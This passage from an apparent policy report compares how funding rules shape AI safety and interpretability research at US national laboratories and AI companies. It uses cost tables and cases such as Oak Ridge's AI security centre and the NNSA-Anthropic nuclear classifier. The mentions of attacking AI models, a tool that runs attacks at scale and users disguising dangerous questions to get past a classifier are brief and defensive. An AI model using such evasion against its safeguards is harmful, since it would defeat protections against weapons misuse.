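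Computational work might slightly reduce the disadvantage for junior researchers, because a postdoc with one GPU can show a panel a surprising result, while a junior experimental physicist may have only a plan and her reputation. Wang and colleagues studied projects much longer than an afternoon's experiment, so their findings apply more to winning an award than to choosing each day's work.

### How much time proposals take

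In *On the Time Spent Preparing Grant Proposals* (2013), Danielle Herbert and colleagues surveyed Australian scientists who had applied to the country's main medical research funder the year before. A new proposal took an average of 38 working days, and a resubmitted one took 28. The researchers estimated that all 3,727 proposals together took about 550 years of working time. About a fifth of the proposals were funded, so scientists spent roughly 160 working days writing proposals for each award. The researchers found no clear sign that spending more time on a proposal improved its chances.

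These figures depend on scientists' memories of how they spent their time, and the Australian medical proposals were long. A laboratory scientist would presumably need much less time to write a short LDRD proposal. But even short proposals can be a heavy burden if few are funded.

For example, suppose each team in the first Genesis round spent 20 working days in total on its proposal. The figures in the earlier section suggest a success rate between 6% and 17%, so applicants would have spent about 120 to 330 days writing for each project that won. An award of $500,000 to $750,000 would pay for about 300 to 450 days of a scientist's time at Fermilab's 2020 rates. If the success rate was near 6%, writing the proposals for each winning project could have taken longer than the research would take in some of the smaller projects.

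In a 2019 paper, Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom modeled competition for scientific funding as a contest. In their model, each scientist decides how much effort to put into a proposal. A better proposal raises her chance of winning but lowers everyone else's, so much of the extra effort cancels out. When a funder can pay for only a small share of the proposals, competition intensifies, and the scientific value lost to proposal writing can roughly equal the value of the funded research. Scientists who also want the award to help them get promoted may put in even more effort.

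Gross and Bergstrom suggested a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws winners at random from the rest. A scientist would then have little reason to keep polishing a proposal that was good enough to enter the draw. The funder would sometimes pass over the best idea, but reviewers often can't identify it reliably anyway.

In the model, writing a proposal has little scientific value. But a team may find a flaw in its experiment while writing and save months of work. This is more likely with an expensive detector than with a small language model, where the researcher could find the flaw by running the experiment.

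Laboratory staff also have an incentive to spend too much time on proposals, perhaps a stronger one than professors on permanent salaries have. A scientist who needs a charge code for next year wants the award partly to cover her own time, so she may keep working on a proposal after the extra work stops being worthwhile for science. At an AI company, a researcher may spend time persuading a manager instead. That takes less writing, but the company has no reason to publish how many hours it takes.

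A laboratory scientist writes one proposal to cover hundreds of experiments. Even if the proposal takes 38 days to write, the time spent on it per experiment can be small, but only if the sponsor lets her choose the experiments as she goes.

### What happens when a grant is late

Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied people in university research groups whose NIH money arrived late. They linked universities' payment records to tax and earnings records, which let them follow people who left science. They then compared changes in employment between people whose group had a funding gap and people whose group didn't (a difference-in-differences method).

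In groups that depended on a single large NIH grant, a funding gap of more than 30 days raised the probability that a person was not working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40%, which implies an increase from about 7.5% to 10.5%. About half of the people who stopped working appear to have left the country permanently, and they became 90% less likely to publish.

The method assumes that the two sets of groups would have changed in similar ways without the delay. This assumption could be wrong if, for example, the groups with funding gaps were already losing people because their research was going badly. Still, the comparison is better evidence than scientists' opinions on whether late money is a problem.

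A laboratory scientist is better protected from a funding gap than a postdoc whose pay comes from one grant. The contractor employs her, she may charge hours to several projects, and overhead may cover her wages for a while between assignments. She is most like the people in the study if she has only one project and no colleague with hours to spare. In that case, a gap of a few weeks might lead her to look for another job.

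The measure that Tham and colleagues used could miss much of the loss in AI research. If an interpretability researcher gets tired of waiting for money and leaves a laboratory for OpenAI, the tax records would still show her working in the US, and she might even continue to publish. A biologist with fewer job offers might have stayed at the laboratory and waited.

Computational work is easier to resume after a funding gap than work that depends on live mice or perishable samples, because a scientist can save her code and return to it two months later. But by then the public model she was studying may be out of date, and someone else may have answered her question, since short experiments are easy for others to do first.

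### Stopping or expanding a project at ARPA-E

The Department of Energy's Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) funds energy technologies that are too risky for most other sponsors. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) describes how it manages that risk. Most public funders interfere little after making a grant, but ARPA-E's staff can abandon, shrink or expand a project by changing its budget or timeline.

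An investor would call these projects *real options*, because the agency can wait for early results before deciding how much more to spend. Suppose ARPA-E has ten projects of $1 million each, and each has a one in ten chance of a major success. If the agency can identify five hopeless projects after spending $300,000 on each, it can stop them and use the $3.5 million it saves to extend the promising ones.

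An ARPA-E manager can quickly end a project that isn't making progress, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*. The threat of an early end made people less adventurous in the lemonade experiment, but it may affect ARPA-E teams differently. The players could pass the test by following the previous manager's advice, whereas an ARPA-E team has promised to try something unproven and may have no safe alternative. ARPA-E can also give more money to a project that is going well, which the game did not allow.

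A team may still hide bad news from a manager who can end its funding. The lemonade experiment suggests one possible remedy, which is to guarantee the team some support when a project ends. A laboratory scientist who knew she would have a month of paid time to look for her next project would have less reason to defend an experiment she no longer believed in.

The evidence for active management is mostly descriptive. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) names active management, a strong director and programme directors with the authority to make decisions as important to the agency. But it cautions that an agency could succeed without these features or fail with them. Goldstein and Kearney also set out to describe ARPA-E's practice, and a description can't show what the same projects would have achieved without active management.

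ARPA-E's programme directors also have unusual freedom in choosing projects. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* compares the projects they chose with those conventional peer review would have selected. The directors tended to favour proposals that divided the reviewers, especially when at least one was enthusiastic. An average score would penalise such proposals. An interpretability idea that excites one reviewer and puzzles two others might therefore do better with an ARPA-E director than in an ordinary competition, if any ARPA-E programme covered the subject.

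Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues argue that the ARPA model suits research that has a practical mission, involves young technologies that may soon improve quickly, and belongs to a field where the existing system of innovation works badly. AI interpretability research arguably meets the first two conditions. The third is harder to judge because AI companies already fund a good deal of this work but don't always share their models or their failures.

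Active management could work for laboratory staff and for computational projects, because the decisions are about money and time, not equipment. It helps less with experiments that last a day. A programme director who reviews a project every few months can double its budget after a good result, but having her approve each change of plan would delay the work, so researchers need the freedom to make daily decisions themselves.

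### Comparing laboratories with AI companies

None of these studies compares national laboratories with AI companies, and a fair comparison would be difficult. If a company's interpretability team produced results twice as fast as a laboratory's, central funding could be the cause, but so could higher pay, more GPUs, better access to models or less demanding security rules.

An experiment that gave a laboratory team and a company team the same question and the same computers would remove the delay it was supposed to measure, because the laboratory team would need a charge code before it could take part. A better study would follow ideas from the day a researcher first wrote them down, including those that never got funding, and record when and why each one reached a first result, changed direction or was dropped. Companies would have to share private records, and researchers at both places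 would have to record even the ideas they might rather leave out.

The Department of Energy's new rules for Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) could support a smaller study much sooner. The August 2026 order ended the requirement that the department approve each project, and laboratories may adopt it at different times. An economist could count the days between a project winning an internal competition and staff charging their first hour to it, before and after each laboratory switched. Laboratories still under the old order would serve as the comparison group. The laboratories already record most of the necessary dates.

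Such a study would cover salaried staff at the right institutions and could look separately at computational projects, which don't have to wait for equipment. It could also test whether faster approval changes what scientists propose. If more scientists started small projects mid-year, or abandoned them after a few months, that would be direct evidence that a funding rule had been holding back exploratory work.

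## Matching safety and interpretability projects to a funding route

Suppose the researcher studying refusals wants to spend a year finding out what makes an open-weight language model, one that anyone can download and run, refuse a dangerous request. She would work on it full-time with one postdoc, and they would use 20,000 GPU-hours. A laboratory could support the project with a sponsor's award, with LDRD money, or with staff hours borrowed from existing projects and free supercomputer time. An AI company could put the same two people on a centrally funded team.

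### One project, four ways to pay

The comparison needs several numbers that nobody publishes. The table marks each one as assumed.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Staff scientist | $150,000 salary, $378,000 to a sponsor | Salary assumed; Fermilab's 2020 rates |
| Postdoc | $90,000 salary, $227,000 to a sponsor | Salary assumed; same rates |
| Computing | $2 per GPU-hour, $40,000 in total | Assumed |
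| Sponsor's decision | 127 days | First Genesis Mission round |
| Work authorisation and charge code | 45 days | Assumed |
| LDRD decision and charge code | 90 days | Assumed |
| User agreement and discretionary computing time | 30 days | Assumed |
| Company manager's decision | 2 days | Assumed |
| Company overhead | $157,000, half of laboratory salaries and benefits | Assumed |
| Approval of a new scope | Six weeks for a sponsor, one week for LDRD | Assumed |

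The comparison also assumes that both people already work at the organisation, that the idea comes on the day a call opens, and that the proposal is funded. The sponsor and LDRD teams rent GPUs from a cloud company and pay overhead on the rental.

| Route | Days to first experiment | Cost of the year | If the hypothesis fails in month two |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Sponsor award | 172 | $657,000 | Under a broad scope, a new idea the same day; under a narrow one, a six-week wait that costs $81,000 |
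| LDRD | 90 | $546,000 | A one-week wait that costs $11,000 |
| Borrowed hours and free computing | 30 | $605,000 from existing sponsors | A new idea only if it fits the existing projects |
| Centrally funded team | 2 | $510,000 at laboratory pay, $1.1 million at triple pay | A new idea the same day, if the manager agrees |

The starting dates differ much more than the costs. With a sponsor's award, the team waits 172 days to begin and then needs about 60 days to learn that its hypothesis is wrong. If the laboratory opened the charge code in 15 days instead of 45, the wait would still be 142 days.

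These times also assume good timing and a winning proposal. If a competition runs once a year and the idea arrives at a random time, the team waits an extra six months on average, which brings the total to nearly a year for a sponsor's award and nine months for LDRD. A team that loses has to start again, and most teams lose in a competition like the first Genesis round.

The LDRD figure is the least certain of the laboratory figures. A short-cycle call at Los Alamos or a mid-year feasibility study at Livermore might cut the 90 days to 30. But Livermore's feasibility studies average about $100,000, less than a fifth of this project's cost.

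LDRD is cheaper than a sponsor's award because it carries less overhead. Some laboratories are more likely than others to approve $546,000 for a researcher and a postdoc. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gave 123 of its 247 LDRD projects more than $500,000 in fiscal year 2025. At Argonne, that request would be three times the average, so the researcher might have to do without the postdoc or work on the project half-time.

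If the team borrows staff hours from existing projects, the staff time still costs $605,000, and those projects' sponsors pay for it. The computing costs the team nothing, since 20,000 GPU-hours is half of the largest award in the 2026 AI call at Berkeley Lab's computing centre. The team can charge the staff hours honestly only if the refusal study falls within what the sponsors agreed to fund, such as a project on tampering with language models. Ten colleagues would each have to give one day a week to make up two full-time people, and few laboratories have ten relevant projects whose staff could spare that day.

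Borrowed hours are more realistic for a pilot. Two scientists working one day a week for three months would cost about $38,000, and they could find out whether the larger project was worth proposing.

The company's cost depends mostly on pay. At laboratory salaries, its team would be the cheapest of the four. If the company paid three times those salaries, an illustrative figure, it would spend nearly twice as much as a laboratory sponsor and start almost six months sooner.

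If the hypothesis fails in month two, the company team can change direction fastest, but its manager could also cite the failure to reassign both people. A written award protects a laboratory team from being reassigned in this way.

### Which money suits which kind of safety work

Quick experiments on open models suit central funding best, because approving one can easily cost more than running it. A laboratory can approximate central funding with LDRD money or a broadly worded award, but a university group or a nonprofit with flexible money would run these experiments just as well.

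Studies of an unreleased model mostly belong at the company that built it. Interpretability researchers need access to the model's internal activity, which companies seldom share. Being a customer doesn't provide that access. In July 2025, Livermore extended a version of Claude to about 10,000 staff, according to Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* (2025). A Livermore scientist with an ordinary account can ask Claude dangerous questions and record the answers, but she can't suppress a pattern of internal activity and ask again.

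Outside checks are still useful because a company can choose which results to publish. An AI company could do the exploratory work with its own staff, then use a cooperative agreement to have a national laboratory repeat the results that matter most for deciding whether to release a model. The experiments are largely fixed by that stage, so the laboratory's slower approvals do less harm.

The laboratories have an advantage in maintaining test suites and datasets that must last for years. Suppose an agency wants to track how well language models answer 2,000 questions about dangerous chemistry. Someone has to replace questions that leak into training data, run the suite on every important new model and keep the old scores comparable. Half of one scientist's time would cost about $189,000 a year at the Fermilab rates, or $1.9 million over ten years. The plan hardly changes from month to month,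 so slow approval of changes matters little.

A company could afford to maintain the evaluation suite, but it might drop it when priorities changed, as OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team less than a year after announcing it. The company would also be evaluating its own product. At a national laboratory, the same contractor often stays in charge for decades, and the scientists have no product launch that depends on the results. LDRD is a bad fit because it limits projects to 36 months, so the work needs a sponsor willing to renew its funding.

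That independence has limits, since the Department of Energy promotes AI through the Genesis Mission and buys it for its laboratories. *Genesis Mission partnership* describes Anthropic's hope to expand its arrangements with the department. A laboratory that relied on Anthropic for models might hesitate to publish an embarrassing result about them. The agency paying for a test suite could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance that the laboratory will publish every unclassified score.

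Evaluations that need classified nuclear knowledge have to involve the government. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a bomb, an evaluator has to know the right answer, which may be classified. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and its laboratories have the people, clearances and secure computers for this work. A sponsor's award from the NNSA suits it well because the agency would need to control the plan even if the money were flexible.

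### Safety projects in the laboratories' own funds

If LDRD is the laboratories' best route for exploratory research, we would expect it to include safety projects. The count below includes projects whose main purpose, judged by title or published summary, is to find, explain or reduce ways AI systems fail, come under attack or cause harm. It excludes projects that use AI for other purposes, such as defending computer networks. A looser count adds projects that try to make AI systems for science or engineering more transparent or reliable.

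| Laboratory | Projects in the FY2025 list | Strict count | Looser count |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Argonne | 133 | 1 | 2 |
| Oak Ridge | 95 | 1 | 2 |

The lists mainly cover projects that had ended, so they leave out many that were still running. Argonne had 191 active projects that year and Oak Ridge had 217.

SAFER-AI, a framework for assessing the risks of new AI technology, is the only clear safety or interpretability project in Argonne National Laboratory's *2025 LDRD Annual Report*. A looser count also includes a project to make a language model for power-grid work more transparent. Both counts rely on project titles, so they could miss a safety study whose title doesn't reveal its subject.

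Oak Ridge's clear case is a study of vulnerabilities in AI models, whose results the laboratory has restricted as controlled information. The looser count adds a project that developed ways to explain AI forecasts of rivers, reservoirs and weather, and to estimate their uncertainty. The count leaves out three Oak Ridge projects on protecting networks and connected devices. One of these used AI as a security tool rather than studying the AI itself. Its researchers trained AI agents to place decoys in a computer network so that an intruder would attack those instead of the real servers.

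The same count isn't possible from Livermore's overview, which features selected projects and divides spending among 11 research areas. None of those areas is AI safety. One project the lab's director highlights uses AI agents on two supercomputers to automate fusion experiments.

Argonne is willing to spend its own money on AI. Judging by their titles, 45 of its 133 projects involve AI, machine learning or the models they produce. These range from software that aligns X-ray mirrors to language models that search for information on nuclear proliferation. No title at either laboratory clearly refers to interpretability research on a general-purpose language model.

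The need for an outside sponsor can't fully explain this, because LDRD doesn't require one. Scientists may not have proposed safety projects, or their laboratories may have turned them down. But sponsors can influence LDRD indirectly. Argonne supports ideas that need more work before they can compete for ordinary programme money, and it offers "Swift" awards of up to a year, partly to help scientists prepare for specific funding opportunities. If no programme office wants interpretability research, a scientist has less reason to propose it even to her own laboratory.

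The laboratories' rejected proposals would help settle this. If Argonne had received 20 interpretability proposals and funded none, its selection process would be the problem, but if it had received none, a faster process would have made no difference.

### How Oak Ridge built a centre for AI security

Oak Ridge set up the Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) in 2023 to study how people can attack or misuse AI systems. For example, an attacker can put a few pieces of black tape on a stop sign so that a car's software fails to recognise it.

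LDRD probably paid for some of CAISER's early research. According to *ORNL launches Center for AI Security Research*, the centre began as an expansion of Oak Ridge National Laboratory's existing AI research initiative, which the laboratory describes as an "internal research investment". In fiscal year 2025, that initiative was one of 12 in the largest part of Oak Ridge's LDRD programme. CAISER's founding director, Edmon Begoli, was also on the team for the vulnerability study in the count above.

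LDRD may also have paid for part of Photon, a CAISER tool that runs many attacks on AI models at once on Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery* explains that this kind of testing used to take a lot of specialist effort. The LDRD study had almost the same subject as Photon, though that doesn't prove that LDRD funded the tool.

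The Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security were partners at CAISER's launch, and GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* also lists DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. A partnership doesn't always involve money, and public figures for CAISER's budget are hard to find. The Department of Energy's accounts show that the Department of Defense paid for $93.4 million of work across the whole of Oak Ridge in fiscal year 2025. The Department of Homeland Security paid for $6.3 million, which is too little to have supported a large AI centre alone.

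The laboratory probably used its own money to build expertise and then looked for agencies that wanted to use it. This is how LDRD is supposed to work, and it gave Oak Ridge a group that could last longer than any single project. This approach probably also influenced what the group studied. CAISER started with cybersecurity, biometrics, intelligence from maps and satellite images, and nuclear nonproliferation, all of which matter to agencies that can fund research. A study of why a language model refuses requests in French would have been harder to fit in, unless the researchers presented it as a way to stop attackers from getting around a model's safeguards.

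### How the NNSA and Anthropic built a nuclear safeguard

In April 2024, the NNSA began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the pilot would continue until February 2025 and include a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of such an advanced model in a top secret environment. The company used its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business for the pilot.

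After a year of testing, the two sides started to develop safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. They built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and concerning ones. It should classify a student's question about how a reactor works as harmless and an attempt to design a weapon as concerning.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* describes how Anthropic and the NNSA divided the work. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs, and Anthropic wrote more than 300 artificial prompts to test the classifier without using customers' conversations. The NNSA then checked the classifier's judgments, and the Department of Energy's national laboratories also took part. The classifier was right 96% of the time, which would mean about 12 mistakes in 300 prompts.

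Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, 16 months after the tests began, and was already using it on a limited share of Claude's traffic, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported. Early results on real conversations were good, according to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*. The company planned to share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

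Public figures on who paid are hard to find, so this account is inferred from the division of work. The NNSA's own employees receive federal salaries and don't need a sponsor. Laboratory scientists would have needed a charge code, most likely funded by the NNSA. Anthropic presumably paid its engineers from its central budget. If so, nobody had to win an open competition for funding, and each side paid for the work it was best placed to do.

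Sixteen months is slow for interpretability research, but Anthropic couldn't have done this work alone. The NNSA had the knowledge, the money and a clear reason to care about the result. Research on refusal in open models has no obvious equivalent partner, so the arrangement would be hard to copy for most interpretability work. It could be easier to copy for research on chemical or biological weapons risks, where other agencies have similar expertise.

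The classifier also needs people to maintain it, because Anthropic will release new models, users will find new ways to disguise their questions, and a test with about 300 prompts gives little information about very rare attempts. A yearly award to a laboratory could support this steady work well.

### Do access, pay and skills matter more?

A sceptic could argue that funding rules are a minor problem because companies have the most advanced models, pay much higher salaries and employ more people who can do interpretability research. Argonne's best interpretability researcher might leave for Anthropic even if the lab gave her a central budget.

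In GovCIO Media & Research's *Energy Lab Officials Highlight Importance of AI Security*, Begoli advised agencies to train their own staff and hire people with advanced degrees, which suggests that skilled people are hard to find.

Each explanation predicts something different, so better evidence could separate them:

- If access is the main problem, laboratory teams should do about as well as company teams on open models and much worse on unreleased ones.
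- If pay is the main problem, laboratories should have money for safety posts that they can't fill, or should lose people soon after training them.
- If skills are the main problem, funded teams should start on time but produce weaker research, and should improve with training even if the funding stays the same.
- If funding rules are the main problem, the same scientist should start experiments sooner, and drop bad ideas faster, on flexible money than on a narrow award.

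The last prediction is the easiest to test. Many laboratory scientists divide their time between LDRD and sponsored projects. Their pay, skills and access to models are the same on both, so an economist could compare how long their ideas take to reach a first result under each. Scientists may save their riskier ideas for LDRD, which would distort the comparison. A laboratory could avoid this by choosing some suitable small ideas at random to fund immediately and sending the rest through the normal process.

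The UK's AI Security Institute is another useful comparison because it has a central budget and tests unreleased models but pays public-sector salaries. If its researchers usually start experiments within days, low pay probably isn't what delays scientists at the US national laboratories. However, this comparison can't separate the effect of funding from the effect of access, because the institute has advantages in both.

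The evidence suggests that the causes affect different stages of a project. In the worked example, the model is public and both researchers are already employed, so the 172-day wait comes entirely from the funding process. For work on unreleased models, access is probably the larger obstacle. Pay and skills may determine whether anyone at the laboratory proposes the project.

Argonne's 45 AI projects are some evidence against a general shortage of AI skills, although someone who can train a model to align X-ray mirrors may know little about why a chatbot refuses requests. They could probably learn, but it would take months, and they would need a charge code for that time.

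### What a laboratory manager could do

A manager can make it easier for her staff to start and stop experiments, even though she can't change how Congress divides its budget or match an AI company's salaries. The table shows the cost of four options at the Fermilab rates, alongside Argonne's average LDRD project of $179,000.

| Option | Cost | What the laboratory gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A standing team of four | $1.5 million a year from a sponsor, or $1.26 million from LDRD | About seven average Argonne projects, if LDRD pays |
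| A reserve for 20 one-month projects | $523,000 a year from LDRD, for staff time | About three average Argonne projects |
| A broad scope agreed in advance | About $17,000 once, for two weeks of a scientist's time | Some certainty for the sponsor about what it will get |
| An engineer shared by four projects | $95,000 a year for each project | Some control over when each project gets help |

A standing team makes most sense for test suites, datasets and classified evaluations, where experience builds up and an agency is likely to return with more work. LDRD could pay for the first three years, but the manager would need a sponsor after that. If the sponsor left and the four scientists had no other projects for three months, their wages and benefits would add about $196,000 to the division's overhead. The manager could limit this risk by asking each scientist to spend a day a week on another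 project, but the team would then progress more slowly.

The reserve would help most with quick experiments on open models. A scientist could submit a one-page description of her question, and one technical manager could answer within a week. Each award would pay for a month of the scientist's time, about $26,000, without requiring her to promise a result. The department's August 2026 order on LDRD makes this easier. The laboratory would have to include the reserve in its LDRD plan and accept that most of the 20 projects would fail. If 15 succeeded, the manager should probably suspect that scientists were proposing work they had already done.

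A broad scope is the cheapest option, and a manager can try it in her next proposal. For the refusal study, she could propose to study how refusal works instead of building a detector, and reassure the sponsor with a short report every three months on what the team had tried and dropped. The extra negotiation would pay for itself if it prevented one six-week wait, which costs $81,000 in the worked example. Some sponsors will still want the detector, but they may agree to leave part of the budget for related questions.

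Shared staff help with a different problem. Small teams often need a particular skill for only a few weeks. An interpretability team might need an engineer to adapt its code to Aurora's Intel GPUs and then have no more work for her until the next large run. Four projects could each pay for a quarter of her year. If one project ended and took three months to replace, the gap would cost the division about $12,000 in wages and benefits. The bigger difficulty is that all four teams may want her in the same week, usually just before a deadline.

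A manager with little money should start with the broad scope and a small reserve, perhaps five projects for about $130,000. She could record how long each idea waited for its first experiment and how many ideas her staff abandoned within the month. Those records would help her decide whether to expand the reserve and give a future sponsor better evidence than another promise of a demonstration in month six.
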